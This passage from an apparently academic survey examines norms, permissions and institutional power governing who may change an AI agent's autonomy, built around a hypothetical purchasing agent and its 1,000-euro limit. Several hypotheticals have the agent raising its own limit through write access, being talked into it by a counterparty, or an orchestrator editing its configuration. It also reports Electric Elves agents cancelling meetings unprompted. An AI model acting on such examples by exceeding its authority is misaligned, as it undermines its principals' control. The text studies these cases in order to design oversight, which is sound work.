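# Who may change an AI agent's autonomy: norms, permissions and electronic institutions in multi-agent systems

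## Agents, norms and what it means to adjust an agent's autonomy

A normative multi-agent system is a group of interacting agents subject to explicit rules, called norms. An agent is a program, robot or person that perceives its surroundings and decides for itself how to act on them to reach a goal. A norm obliges, forbids or permits an action, or defines what an action counts as, as when a signature counts as approval. Computer scientists began to build such systems in the 1990s, borrowing from logic, law and sociology, because they expected programs from many different makers to trade and cooperate with nobody in charge of the whole. One question for the field is who may change how much an agent does on its own. Somebody must be able to widen, narrow or remove an agent's freedom to act. The system must prevent everybody else from doing so, and an outsider should be able to find out afterwards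 what happened.

Kampik, Mansour and colleagues (2022), in *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web*, describe a multi-agent system as a changing set of agents in an environment they share with tools and resources that do not act on their own, which the paper calls artefacts. For example, a program that decides when to pay is an agent, and it may use a payment service, which is an artefact. A multi-agent system is open when its agents come from different makers and join and leave over time, and no single authority controls their internal workings.

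For most of the field's history, programmers wrote agents' decision rules by hand. The most common kind of scripted agent stores beliefs about the world, goals, and plans it has committed to, and each rule ties a goal and a condition to a plan. When the agent does something odd, a programmer can look for the rule that fired. Kampik and colleagues survey platforms for writing such agents and report that industry had barely begun to adopt them. The agents that have spread since are mostly learned agents, usually programs that are built on a language model and take their instructions as text. Their behaviour comes from training, so a programmer can't find a line inside the model that, for example, stops an order at 1,000 euros.

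### A purchasing agent and its limit

Suppose firm Alpha runs a purchasing agent, P, which looks for suppliers, bargains over prices and places orders. P may spend up to 1,000 euros per order without approval, but must ask before spending more. An orchestrating agent, O, divides up Alpha's work and assigns P its share. A manager, M, owns both P and O. P bargains with B, the sales agent of another firm, Beta. Alpha did not build B and cannot inspect it, so the system is open. An agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts, so Alpha is P's principal and Beta is B's.

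The 1,000-euro limit is an autonomy setting, a recorded value that fixes what an agent may do without asking. P's list of tools and its approval requirements are autonomy settings too. Later, the recorded limit changes to 5,000 euros. An auditor who reads the record wants to know who changed the limit and whether that party had the authority, but the stored number is the same whoever changed it. M may have done it on purpose, O may have done it to clear a backlog, or P may have done it because it happened to have write access to its own configuration. B may even have talked P into it.

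### From social laws to normative systems

In 1992, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz made an early and influential proposal for keeping order among agents through rules they called social laws, which they developed in a 1995 journal article. Guido Boella, Leendert van der Torre and Harko Verhagen recount the idea in their introduction to the *Proceedings of the Symposium on Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (2005), published by AISB, Britain's artificial-intelligence society. Agents that share resources get in each other's way, as drivers would without traffic rules. A social law removes some of each agent's strategies, turning the original game into a smaller one. A good law prevents collisions while still letting the agents reach their goals.

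A social law would remove every unapproved order above 1,000 euros from the actions available to P. P would then have no way to break the rule, and the theory offers little guidance on what should happen if it did. In the 1995 version, the designer also fixes the law before the system starts, so the question of who may amend it during operation does not arise.

The field's other root is in legal philosophy and deontic logic, the formal study of obligation that Georg Henrik von Wright founded in 1951. Von Wright noticed that obligation relates to permission as necessity relates to possibility, since an act is permitted if there is no obligation to refrain from it. From 1991 a series of workshops carried this logic into computer science. The organisers complained that specifications of computer systems usually just excluded illegal behaviour, when designers badly needed to state what should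 happen if it occurred. The AISB introduction illustrates the two approaches with public transport. A metro gate keeps out anyone without a ticket, whereas anyone can board a train, and an inspector fines those who have not paid.

By 2005 there was enough work of this kind for a first symposium, and a version of the Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen introduction appeared in a journal the year after. The field it describes already covered more than fixed laws. Verhagen's 2000 doctoral thesis, for instance, described agents that reason about the norms that apply to them and can influence those norms. In that framework, the legitimacy of an agent's goals depends on the norms of its society. An agent that can influence the norms its own goals are judged by is close to the case of P editing its own limit.

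### Why one scale of autonomy is too coarse

Adjusting an agent's autonomy means changing what it may do or decide on its own. This is useful because no fixed amount of autonomy suits every situation. In Noriega and Padget's workshop volume, *Preliminary Proceedings of COIN 2007 @ DURHAM* (2007), Bob van der Vecht and colleagues simulated a fire brigade with one coordinator and four firefighters. In one version the firefighters obeyed the coordinator's orders, and in the other they ignored the coordinator and acted on what they saw around them. The score was the time in seconds until every fire was out.

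| Situation | Firefighters obey | Firefighters decide alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fires spread evenly, coordinator sees everything | 38.7 | 36.8 |
| Coordinator sees only half the world at once | 93.8 | 69.8 |
| Fires spread unevenly | 36.8 | 66.6 |

The exact figures mean little outside this toy world, but the reversal between the last two rows is plausible, since obedience helps when the superior knows more and wastes time when the subordinate does.

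Van der Vecht and colleagues also note that researchers share no common definition of autonomy. They measure it by how far other agents influence an agent's decision. Others rank autonomy in levels. At the lowest level an agent may only carry out a task, at the next it may plan how, at the third it may find its own goals, and at the top it may violate the organisation's norms. Such a ranking is convenient, but it hides the fact that an agent can gain autonomy in one respect and not in the others.

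In 2004, Jeffrey Bradshaw and colleagues, who built KAoS, a system for governing agents by explicit policies, separated a descriptive side of autonomy, what an agent is able to do, from a prescriptive side, what it may or must do. One can then separately adjust an agent's capabilities, the possibilities its surroundings offer, its permissions or its obligations. KAoS policies change the prescriptive side by authorising or forbidding an action, or by imposing or waiving a requirement to perform one.

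Four changes to P show what gets lost when a firm records only that an agent has gone up a level.

Alpha might connect P to a supplier portal that it could not reach before. This new tool enlarges P's ability, meaning what P can in fact do, whether or not any rule allows it. Or Alpha might lift a ban on buying second-hand equipment. P could always have sent such an order, but now the order breaks no rule, so P has gained a permission. O might give P a new goal, such as fast delivery instead of low cost. P would then make different purchases with the same tools and rules. Lastly, somebody might raise the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 euros, which reduces P's duty to ask for approval. P could already buy something for 3,000 euros if it got approval first, but now no second party looks at the order beforehand.

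Relaxing the duty to ask for approval strictly speaking creates a permission, because an unapproved order for 3,000 euros used to break a rule and no longer does. It should still have its own name, because raising the limit removes a check, whereas lifting the ban on used equipment leaves every existing check in place. In a real firm, different people would probably also be responsible for the four changes: a systems administrator for the portal, a compliance officer for the ban, whoever directs the work for the goal, and M for the limit.

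### Delegation, and who fills in the blanks

An agent's autonomy can also change while every recorded setting stays the same. In *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999), Falcone and Castelfranchi traced an agent's autonomy to how a client delegates a task. In closed delegation, the client specifies the task completely, for example by telling P to buy twenty chairs of a particular model from Beta at 45 euros each. In open delegation, the client gives only a result or an abstract action, such as making sure the new staff have somewhere to sit by Monday. Either instruction may lead to a 900-euro order, well under P's limit, but the open one lets P choose the product, supplier and timing. Falcone and Castelfranchi regard some openness as unavoidable because the client often lacks the local and current knowledge needed to specify the task fully.

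The client also has to decide who checks the result. O can verify P's purchase itself, ask a third agent to do so, leave the checking to P, or skip the check. An instruction to P may well not specify which, and then it depends on the two agents' roles or their past dealings.

The agent can also help in different ways. If O asks for twenty chairs, P gives literal help by buying them and overhelps by adding desks. It gives critical help if it gets the chairs another way, perhaps from a cheaper supplier than the one O named, and critical overhelp if it also adds desks. In hyper-critical help, which goes furthest, P discovers that Alpha is about to leave the building and buys nothing, which serves an interest that O had not considered. Falcone and Castelfranchi see value in all of these, but also a drawback, since an agent clever enough to improve on its instructions is less likely to do exactly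 what the client expected. They set aside agents with goals of their own and study conflicts that come from too much willingness to help.

A later article, *The Human in the Loop of a Delegated Agent* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2001), describes the adjustment of autonomy as bilateral. The client can widen or narrow the agent's mandate, and the agent can have both cooperative reasons to change it and the ability to do so. The article connects the client's adjustments with a crisis of trust, and the agent's with a disagreement about trust, when the agent has more or less confidence in itself or in the circumstances than the client has. This describes real collaboration well, since a good assistant does sometimes exceed instructions. But P's confidence that it can handle 5,000 euros only gives it a reason to raise the limit, and write access only gives it the ability, so P still lacks the authority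 to do so.

In *Governing AI Economic Agency*, a paper for the 2026 COINE workshop on norms and institutions for multi-agent systems, Elsa Donnat uses "autonomy" to mean the independence with which an agent carries out eight operational functions: perception, modelling, planning, decision-making, execution, orchestration of other agents, memory and learning. An agent's autonomy is then a list of eight values, and two agents with the same total can carry quite different risks. One version of P might search the whole web for suppliers but leave a human to send the orders. Another might buy from a fixed list and send the orders itself. The two could have the same average score, though only the second can spend money unsupervised.

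Donnat's scheme uses "agency" in an unusual sense, to mean the capacity to set goals and to define the boundaries within which the eight functions run. These boundaries include the choice of system, the actions its surroundings make feasible, and its authorisations. Agency normally belongs to the principal, so an agent that can change its own authorisation levels has gained some agency in addition to whatever autonomy it had. The proposal is conceptual, and its eight categories could be drawn differently, but the distinction is useful because it gives a reason to treat differently two events that look alike in a log. When M raises the limit, P remains a purchaser with more autonomy, but if P can raise the limit itself, it has taken over part of M's job, even when it leaves the limit unchanged.

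### When to hand over a decision

The most developed work on adjustable autonomy starts from a narrower problem, in which an agent facing a single decision must choose whether to make it or pass it to someone else. The standard treatment is *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002). It grew out of the Electric Elves, a system that a research group at the University of Southern California used for more than six months. Each researcher had a software proxy called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, volunteer its user for presentations and order lunch. The hardest decision Friday regularly faced was judging whether its user would get to a meeting on time. The user knew best, but asking interrupted the user's work, and colleagues waited in the meeting room until the user answered.

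The first version of Friday learned from its user in a simple way. For each decision, it recorded about a dozen attributes of the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether it should make such decisions alone in future. A standard algorithm, C4.5, turned the answers into two decision trees, one for what to do and one for whether to ask first. Early tests went well, but it later emerged that when Friday had learned to ask first and the user didn't answer, it would wait forever, wasting the other attendees' time. The developers added a time-out so that Friday acted alone if the user didn't answer within five minutes.

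Scerri and colleagues recorded some dramatic failures while the system ran around the clock. One Friday agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had over-generalised from its training examples. Another cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the time-out forced it to choose. A third correctly applied a rule it had learned and delayed one meeting almost fifty times, by five minutes each time. A fourth volunteered its user for a presentation he did not want to give.

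Scerri and colleagues rightly treat these as errors of planning and cost. The errors can also be read as mistakes about authority, though the article does not put it that way. The second decision tree in effect set the agent's autonomy, but no person had chosen that setting. Users had agreed to autonomous action in some cases, and the algorithm extended their consent to cases they had never seen. Under the time-out, five minutes of silence counted as permission to cancel a meeting.

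The replacement lets the agent plan a sequence of steps instead of choosing once between asking and acting. Formally, a problem consists of an agent, a joint activity, the agent's role in it, the constraints that tie this role to the roles of others, a decision *d*, and a set *E* of entities capable of making that decision. At each step of its strategy, the agent can either transfer control to a member of *E* for a limited time or accept a penalty to change the constraints, for example by postponing the meeting. In the strategy H(5)A, the agent gives the human five minutes to decide, then makes the decision itself if the human has not.

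Each strategy has an expected utility. The value of a decision made at time *t* is its expected quality minus the cost that the team has run up by waiting. For "ask the human until time *T*, then act", with *f* as the probability density of the human's response time and *F*(*T*) as the chance of an answer by *T*, the formula comes to

EU = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) · [*Q*ₕ(*t*) − *W*(*t*)] d*t* + (1 − *F*(*T*)) · [*Q*ₐ(*T*) − *W*(*T*)]

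where *Q*ₕ and *Q*ₐ are the quality of the human's and the agent's decisions and *W* is the cost of waiting. The agent picks the strategy with the highest value.

Invented figures for P show how this works. B offers a machine for 3,000 euros, and someone has to accept or decline. M's decision would be worth 200 euros to Alpha on average, and P's would be worth 100. Waiting costs 3 euros a minute for at most an hour, so at most 180 euros. M answers after five minutes with probability 0.6, and otherwise only after the hour is up. P can also pay B 20 euros at ten minutes to hold the offer. This pauses the waiting cost, and M answers during the hold with probability 0.9.

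| Strategy | Calculation | Expected value (euros) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P decides at once | 100 | 100 |
| Ask M and wait | 0.6 × (200 − 15) + 0.4 × (200 − 180) | 119 |
| Ask M for ten minutes, then P decides | 0.6 × 185 + 0.4 × (100 − 30) | 139 |
| Ask M for ten minutes, pay for a hold, ask again, then P decides | 0.6 × 185 + 0.4 × (0.9 × 150 + 0.1 × 50) | 167 |

The longest strategy wins because it gives M a second chance to answer with only a small loss. The first Fridays lacked this behaviour. In the deployed system, Scerri and colleagues computed such strategies with Markov decision processes, models used to evaluate uncertain sequences of future events and the losses they involve. The new version made many thousands of decisions about autonomy over several months. Its builders found those decisions consistently sensible. They were judging their own system in their own workplace, but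 the contrast with the fifty postponements is clear.

The answer depends heavily on the inputs. If waiting costs nothing, asking M and waiting is worth 200 euros and is the best option in the table. At 3 euros a minute, it comes third. Whoever enters the waiting cost therefore decides how often P acts alone, although that figure would not normally be listed among P's permissions. Autonomy also need not rise or fall steadily as an input increases. In experiments by Scerri and colleagues, an agent could act more autonomously when the penalty for changing the team's arrangements was very low or very high, and less so in between.

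### Who may move control

If M stays silent, the winning strategy in the table ends with P buying the 3,000-euro machine, although P has permission to spend only 1,000 euros. The arithmetic cannot show this defect. P belongs to the set *E* because it is capable of deciding, which is all the definition requires.

Scerri and colleagues encountered part of this problem in practice. Some users wanted a guarantee that certain decisions would always come to them, so the developers added safety constraints, which let a user forbid or require specific actions by Friday. A constraint against unapproved orders above 1,000 euros would solve the problem in the example, but the question would then be who may write the constraint and who may delete it. The answer was fairly obvious when each user had one Friday, but it is less so for P, which has an owner, an orchestrator that gives it work and a counterparty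 with an interest in larger orders.

The rest of this literature is mostly about when control should move, and seldom about who has the authority to move it. The firefighters in the extended version of van der Vecht's model regulate their own obedience and may decide to disregard the organisation's rules in some situations. Bradshaw and colleagues allowed that a human, the agent or other software might start an adjustment. Donnat assigns a principal to draw the boundaries, but adds that the AI system may end up drawing them, by design, by delegation or because it operates so independently. The closest thing to a rule of authority is a scheme by Barber and Martin, summarised by van der Vecht and colleagues, in which an agent proposes a new way of sharing out decisions and the other agents can accept or reject it. Even there, the change depends on the agents' consent, and M, who owns P, has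 no special standing. Alpha's auditor needs a rule that names the parties entitled to replace 1,000 with 5,000, and a way to tell a valid change from one that somebody was merely able to make.

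## Ability, permission and institutional power

"Who may change P's limit?" can mean who is able to change the number, who is allowed to change it, or whose change is valid under Alpha's rules. Artikis and Pitt's *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, a tutorial on specifying rule-governed agents, separates the same three senses of "can": physical capability, permission and institutional power. Institutional power is the capacity, given by an institution's rules, to change a fact of that institution by a recognised act. The institution can be as large as a legal system or as small as Alpha's purchasing policy.

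Computer jargon makes ability, permission and institutional power easy to confuse. When an administrator gives O "write permission" on P's configuration file, O gains what is strictly speaking an ability, because O can now write to the file. O may still not be allowed to write 5,000 there under any rule, and writing it may not actually make P's limit 5,000.

### Powers and liabilities in law

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld drew these distinctions for law in 1913. He complained that judges used the word "right" for several different relations, and he sorted them into pairs. In the strict sense, X has a right that Y stay off X's land if Y owes X a duty to stay off it. A privilege is the absence of a duty, which is close to what computer scientists mean by a permission. X has the privilege of walking on the land because X has no duty to stay off it.

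A legal power is the ability to change somebody's legal position by a voluntary act, and the person whose position would change has a matching liability. Liability here means only exposure to change, which may be welcome. One of Hohfeld's examples is a letter offering to sell land for $10,000. The recipient gains the power to bind both sides by posting an acceptance, and if the land is worth $15,000, that power is worth about $5,000. If X has no power over Y's legal position, X has a disability and Y has an immunity.

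Under Alpha's rules, M has the power to raise P's limit. P has the matching liability, since its limit can change without its agreement. B has a disability, so nothing B writes while bargaining can change the 1,000-euro limit.

Hohfeld also saw that a person can have a power without the privilege of using it. A landowner who has promised Y never to sell to Z can still transfer ownership to Z, but the sale breaks the promise to Y.

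His analysis also shows that P's limit is ambiguous. Hohfeld described appointing an agent as granting powers, because the agent can then bind the principal to contracts. The 1,000-euro limit may restrict only P's permission, in which case an unapproved order for 3,000 euros breaks Alpha's rules but Alpha still has to pay Beta. Or it may restrict P's power to bind Alpha, in which case Beta has no contract. The two firms would be wise to settle this before P's first order. In the rest of the example, the limit restricts only P's permission.

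### How a signature comes to raise a limit

A programmer who has a list of powers still needs to know which events exercise them. The usual answer uses what the philosopher John Searle calls constitutive rules, which create an activity instead of regulating one that people could carry on anyway. Searle gives their general form in *Human Social Reality and Language* as "X counts as Y in context C". Kicking a ball into the net counts as a goal in football, and saying certain words counts as making a promise. In Alpha's purchasing department, M's signature on a change form counts as raising P's limit.

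Such rules can form chains. For example, clicking "approve" may count as signing the form, which in turn counts as raising the limit. Such rules can also arise without anyone adopting them, as happened with Friday's time-out.

Smit and Buekens (2023) reject part of Searle's position, arguing that institutions revise their classifications in response to regulatory pressure and not to describe the world better, so institutional categories such as countries, borders and kings are poorly suited to science. Counts-as rules can still be used to write a specification, which is all Alpha needs. But the argument gives the auditor reason for caution, because "approved by M" may cover both a considered decision and a click made without thinking.

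Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot gave counts-as rules a logic in 1996 and treated institutional power as a special case of them. In their style of notation, M's power looks like this:

E_M(form signed) ⇒_Alpha E_Alpha(limit = 5,000)

E_M(form signed) means that M sees to it that the form is signed, and the arrow means "counts, in Alpha, as". The whole line means that M's signing the form counts in Alpha as Alpha's setting the limit to 5,000 euros. The subscript on the arrow limits the rule to Alpha, so the same signature would have no effect at Beta.

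Jones and Sergot needed a special arrow because the ordinary "if … then" of classical logic permits too many inferences. If "A implies B" is true, so is "A implies B or C", for any C. Applied to M, a signature that counts as raising the limit would also count as either raising the limit or dismissing the auditor. Jones and Sergot found such conclusions bizarre and built a weaker conditional that avoids them.

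Jones and Sergot's best-known illustration is about a priest, an example they borrowed from the logician David Makinson. Artikis and Sergot retell it in *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*. The priest's superiors have told him not to marry a couple if only one of them belongs to the religion, unless both promise to raise their children in it. If he performs the ceremony without the promise, the couple are still married under the church's own rules, but he may face a reprimand or worse. He therefore has the power to marry them but not the permission. Jones and Sergot added that if he falls ill, he can't perform the ceremony, although he keeps the power to marry them.

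Artikis and Sergot call an act valid if and only if the agent had the institutional power to perform it at that time. The marriage is valid on this definition, despite the reprimand. If M moved to another department on Monday, a form that M signs on Tuesday has no effect because M no longer has the institutional power, even if M's account still works.

### A chair and a shared resource

Artikis and Pitt show how to turn these ideas into rules that a computer can execute. In their resource-sharing protocol, one agent is the chair and the others are subjects, who ask for exclusive use of a resource such as a file. The chair assigns it to one subject for 60 units of time. The "best candidate" is the subject who ought to get the resource next. A table in the tutorial gives separate conditions for power, permission and obligation, which come to the following in words:

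| Act | Has the power if | Has permission if | Has an obligation if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A subject requests the resource | It has no request pending | It is a subject | Never |
| The chair assigns it to S | Nobody holds it and S has requested it | Nobody holds it and S is the best candidate | Never |
| The chair takes it back from S | S's time is up and S is not the best candidate | S's time is up and S is not the best candidate | S's time is up and another subject is the best candidate |

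The table has no column for ability. Artikis and Sergot put ability in a separate layer of rules for another example, a protocol for buying digital goods. In that protocol, a consumer is able to send a payment order only if the money in its account, including any overdraft, covers the price.

Two rules do most of the work when the chair assigns the resource. The tutorial has them in C+, a formal language for describing what actions change. With the notation slightly simplified, they are:

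```
caused powAssign(C, S) if role_of(C) = chair,
                          nobody holds the resource,
                          S has requested it

assign(C, S) causes status(S) = now + 60 if powAssign(C, S)
```

The top rule specifies when C has the power to assign the resource to S. Under the bottom rule, the effect rule, if C has that power and sends the message, S holds the resource for the next 60 time units. If C lacks the power, the effect rule does not fire. Facts in this specification persist until a rule changes them, so the message does not change who holds the resource.

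Permission appears in neither rule, so the chair can make an assignment it isn't permitted to make. In a sample run in the tutorial, subjects 1, 4 and 2 request the resource, and subject 1 is the best candidate. The chair has the power to assign the resource to any of the three, but permission to assign it only to subject 1. If it chooses subject 4, as it does in this run, the specification gives subject 4 the resource for the next 60 units and the chair incurs a sanction. Artikis and Pitt suggest that the chair might temporarily lose its power to assign as a penalty, which would require adding one condition to the top rule.

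### The same rules for P's limit

Artikis and Pitt wrote about access to a resource and not about autonomy, but their rules carry over to P's limit with little change. Suppose Alpha lets P's manager raise the limit to any amount up to 10,000 euros:

```
caused powRaise(A, v) if manager_of(P) = A,
                         limit(P) < v,
                         v ≤ 10,000

raise(A, v) causes limit(P) = v if powRaise(A, v)
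```

Here `raise` stands for submitting the change form, and `limit(P)` is the limit in force under Alpha's rules. M can change the limit from 1,000 to 5,000 by submitting the form. If O submits the same form, the limit stays at 1,000, because `manager_of(P) = O` is false and O therefore has no power to change it. The rule also constrains M, who cannot set the limit to 50,000.

Editing the configuration file calls for a rule of its own:

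```
write(A, v) causes file(P) = v if can_write(A)
```

This rule describes ability regardless of role, and it changes a different fact, the stored number. After O writes 5,000 into the file, `file(P)` is 5,000 and `limit(P)` is still 1,000. Software that reads only the file will still let P overspend, so the mismatch is a matter for enforcement. But the specification can at least record that the two numbers differ, whereas an organisation that keeps only the file has no way to record that the file is wrong.

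Alpha also needs rules of permission. Say that M may not raise any limits this quarter because of a spending freeze, that O may not edit P's configuration, and that P may send a `raise` message whenever it likes, since Alpha wants to learn when the limit gets in the way. Ability, power and permission are independent, which gives eight combinations. Five of them are worth telling apart:

| Attempt | Able | Has power | Has permission | Limit in force afterwards |
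| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M submits the form in a normal quarter | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5,000 |
| M submits the form during the freeze | Yes | Yes | No | 5,000, and M has broken a rule |
| O writes 5,000 into the file | Yes | No | No | 1,000, and O has broken a rule |
| P sends a `raise` message | Yes | No | Yes | 1,000 |
| M is locked out of the system in a normal quarter | No | Yes | Yes | 1,000 |

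In the other three combinations, somebody who is unable to act also lacks power, permission or both, and nothing happens.

Alpha lets M's forbidden change stand, but it could instead write the freeze into the power rule, so that the form has no effect until the quarter ends. Each choice suits some cases. Artikis and Pitt's tutorial also covers a voting procedure in which the chair always has the power to close the ballot but has permission only after a set time. An early closing still takes effect, but the chair may face a sanction, which applies only if somebody objects. The waiting time protects the voters, since nobody should stop them from using their power to vote. The tutorial does not explain why an early closing takes effect, but a plausible reason is that everyone needs to know whether voting is over, and few of them will have kept track of the time. Similarly, if P places twenty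 orders under the new limit before anyone remembers the freeze, it's simpler to reprimand M than to work out which orders lacked approval. But if one large purchase could ruin Alpha, it's much better to make the change invalid than to reprimand M afterwards.

P's message is harmless for the opposite reason. P has permission to send it, but it has no effect. Similarly, in the chaired protocol, a subject with a request already pending is permitted to ask again but lacks the institutional power to make a second request, so asking again changes nothing and no penalty is necessary.

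A first request in that protocol has an effect, because the chair can assign the resource only to a subject who has requested it. Requesting is therefore also a power, though a smaller one than assigning. Alpha could similarly let M raise P's limit only after P has asked. P would then have a part in the procedure but could not complete it alone.

Locking M out does not transfer M's power to anybody else. O may have the only working account and good reasons to act, but these do not make its edit any more valid. A firm that foresees such a lockout would name a deputy in the rules.

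### Weak and strong permission

So far, "permission" has meant only that an act breaks no rule, which logicians call weak permission. An act has strong permission if some rule expressly allows it. Von Wright's definition is the weak one. In the historical chapter that opens the *Handbook of Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Gabbay, Horty and colleagues, Risto Hilpinen and Paul McNamara report that fourteenth-century logicians already defined permission this way. A later chapter by Sven Ove Hansson treats permission as a concept in its own right rather than simply as the counterpart of obligation.

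Suppose Alpha's rules have never mentioned second-hand equipment. P then has weak permission to buy it, although nobody decided to grant that permission. If M issues a rule that P may buy it, P has strong permission. P might make the same purchases before and after the rule, but the auditor can now examine the grant, its date, and whether M had the power to make it.

Weak and strong permissions also respond differently to a change of default. If Alpha decides that P may do only what some rule allows, P loses every weak permission and keeps the strong ones. The chair in Artikis and Pitt's protocol already works under such a default, because it incurs a sanction for any assignment that its permission rule does not cover. This default is probably safer for an agent that spends money, but somebody must write a rule for each harmless thing that P does, and P must stop and ask whenever they have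 missed one.

Strong permission can look like power. In ordinary English, a rule that "O may raise P's limit" would usually give O both the permission and the power to raise it. Read strictly as a permission, it guarantees only that O breaks no rule by trying. Alpha's policy should therefore state separately whether O's change takes effect.

### Why permissions are not enough

It would be convenient if a list of permissions, weak or strong, could settle who may adjust an agent's autonomy. The argument that it can't, applied to P's limit, has four steps:

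1. After any attempt to change P's limit, Alpha's rules should determine which limit is in force.
2. A permission determines whether an attempt breaks a rule.
3. Two sets of rules can agree on every permission and still disagree about which limit is in force after the same attempt.
4. So permissions alone do not determine which limit is in force, and Alpha also needs rules about whose acts change it.

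The argument depends almost entirely on step 3. Artikis and Sergot work through a relevant example, though they don't use it to make this argument. In NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods, merchants present quotes and consumers accept them. A merchant has permission to send a consumer a quote if the consumer has asked for one, or if the merchant has sent that consumer fewer than ten unsolicited quotes. Artikis and Sergot give two alternative rules for the merchant's power.

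Under the broad rule, a merchant can make a valid quote to any consumer. The eleventh unsolicited quote breaks a rule, but the consumer can still accept it and create a contract. Under the narrow rule, a merchant can make a valid quote only to a consumer who has asked. An unsolicited third quote breaks no rule, but the consumer cannot accept it because it is not a valid quote. The permissions for sending quotes are identical in both versions, yet the parties can end up with different contracts. Similarly, Alpha can forbid M's freeze but let the change stand, or forbid it and treat it as void.

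Step 1 is hard to reject for a spending limit, because P has to act on some number tomorrow morning, whoever is to blame for it. A firm that cared only about whom to blame could reject step 1, since permissions would be enough for that purpose.

A designer could also stipulate that an agent has permission to perform an act if and only if it has the power to do so. Artikis and Sergot mention this option, and they stress that permission and power have no fixed relationship in general. With this stipulation, a list of permissions would settle which limit is in force. But the stipulation is an extra rule about effects, so the designer has added what step 4 requires.

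In *The Design of Intelligent Socio-Technical Systems*, Jones, Artikis and Pitt take the same view of norm-governed systems in general, holding that any reasonably comprehensive model must cover institutional power as well as obligations and permissions. They criticise a widely used standard for role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to job roles and then assigns people to the roles. The standard's descriptions of a role start from permissions but soon bring in responsibilities, qualifications and authority, without clearly explaining how these fit together.

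Jones and colleagues also criticise a 2010 model of normative power by Nir Oren and colleagues, which lists the agents able to exercise each power. For example, any professor can oblige a student to write a conference paper. They object that the model doesn't explain "able to exercise", so its meaning depends on how a human reader understands the words. One could make a similar complaint about `powRaise`, which is only a label until an effect rule uses it. A specification that lists M's powers without such rules leaves their meaning undefined.

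### Is a power just a permission plus a cause?

A sceptic may accept all this and still see no need for a new concept. On this view, M's power consists of a permission to submit the form and a causal rule by which submitting it changes the limit, both of which programmers already have.

Permission is the easier of the two to rule out as part of institutional power, because the power can remain without it. M keeps the power during the freeze, when M has no permission to use it, just as the priest can validly marry a couple against his instructions.

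*A dynamic logic of institutional actions* (Herzig, Lorini and Troquard) distinguishes causality from counts-as, and physical actions from institutional ones. When O and M type the same characters into the same form, they cause the same physical changes in the computer, but only M's typing raises the limit, because of M's role. Alpha can also repeal the counts-as rule. M's typing would then have the same physical effects as before but would no longer raise the limit.

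Sileno, Boer and van Engers go further and argue that neither logical conditionals nor causal connectives can completely capture constitutive rules. They use supervenience instead, a relation in which facts at one level cannot differ unless facts at a lower level differ too. On this view, M raises the limit by signing the form, and the raising is not a later event that the signature causes.

Still, the sceptic has a point about code. The effect rule in C+ contains the word "causes", and a programmer could delete `powRaise` and copy its conditions into the effect rule without changing how P's limit behaves. But Alpha would lose a separate fact that other rules can refer to. It could no longer simply write that M's deputy has M's power during August, or that a sanction suspends that power.

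In a more radical version of the objection, the limit is no longer an institutional fact, and there are only permissions to place orders. For example, P may place an unapproved order for 3,000 euros if M has signed a form for at least that amount and has not since signed one for less. Such permissions can produce the right verdict on every order, but the condition about M's signature must be repeated in the rule for checking invoices, the rule for reimbursing Beta and any other rule that depends on P's limit. When Alpha replaces M, somebody has to find and correct all these rules, whereas with a rule of power Alpha changes one entry, `manager_of(P)`.

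## Hierarchies of authority, delegation and revocation

Under Alpha's rules, the entry `manager_of(P) = M` gives M the power to raise P's limit, but somebody must have had the power to make that entry. M may also want to delegate part of this power to O, so that small changes don't have to wait while M is away. Alpha then has more than one authority, so its rules must specify whose decision prevails and what happens to O's decisions if M later revokes the power.

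### When two authorities disagree

Suppose M permits P to place orders of up to 1,000 euros without approval. After several bad purchases, O tells P to get approval for every order. P is now about to place an order for 800 euros.

Boella and van der Torre developed a logic for such conflicts and published it in full in 2008. *Multiagent Games with Permissive Norms* (Hansen and van der Torre, 2008) presents it for a summer-school course, starting from a story by the legal philosopher Eugenio Bulygin. In the story, a king called Rex appoints a Minister with power to make laws. The Minister's commands bind people as firmly as Rex's own, but the Minister cannot alter anything Rex has commanded or permitted. If Rex permits hunting on Saturdays and the Minister then bans hunting all week, the ban has no effect on Saturdays.

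Rex's permission limited what the Minister could forbid later. It did not lift a ban, since none existed when Rex gave it. Weak permission, the absence of a prohibition, could not have limited the Minister. Hunting on Mondays was also weakly permitted, and the Minister's ban ended that permission.

The same reasoning applies to P's order, though Boella and van der Torre wrote about norms in general and not about agents' autonomy. In a slightly simplified notation:

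```
s = the order is for at most 1,000 euros
u = P orders without approval

M's permission    p: if s, then u is permitted
O's prohibition   g: in all cases, not u
Ranking           p is above g, because M is above O
```

For the 800-euro order, *s* is true, and the derivation runs as follows:

1. Keep as many norms as possible, as long as the prohibitions kept do not contradict any permission kept. (The logic tests permissions one at a time, because an agent may have permission to go and permission to stay without being able to do both.)
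2. Keeping both *p* and *g* fails, because *g* gives "not *u*" and *p* gives "*u*". The largest sets that pass are {*p*} and {*g*}.
3. Since *p* ranks above *g*, {*p*} is the preferred set.
4. {*p*} contains no prohibition, so P may order without approval.

If the order is for 3,000 euros, *s* is false and *p* does not apply. Both norms can stay, and *g* forbids the unapproved order.

M's permission therefore stops O from narrowing P's autonomy below 1,000 euros. M's higher rank also stops O from widening P's autonomy against M's prohibitions. If M forbids unapproved orders above 1,000 euros and O permits them up to 5,000, the two norms conflict over a 3,000-euro order, and M's prohibition takes precedence. If O ranked above M, O's permission would be an exception to M's prohibition, as self-defence is an exception to the ban on killing. Developers of language models use a comparable ranking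 when they train a model to put the developers' instructions above a user's.

Boella and van der Torre also distinguish weak from strong redundancy. A norm is weakly redundant if deleting it would change nothing at present, and strongly redundant if deleting it would change nothing no matter what norms anyone added later. M's permission was probably only weakly redundant before O acted. An administrator who deleted permissions from Alpha's rulebook because they seemed to have no effect would have removed P's protection against O.

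Separately from rank, the logic gives every authority an area of competence, meaning a set of matters on which it may issue norms. If O's competence covers only delivery dates, its rule about approvals is defective even if M has never mentioned approvals.

### Rulebooks that answer to other rulebooks

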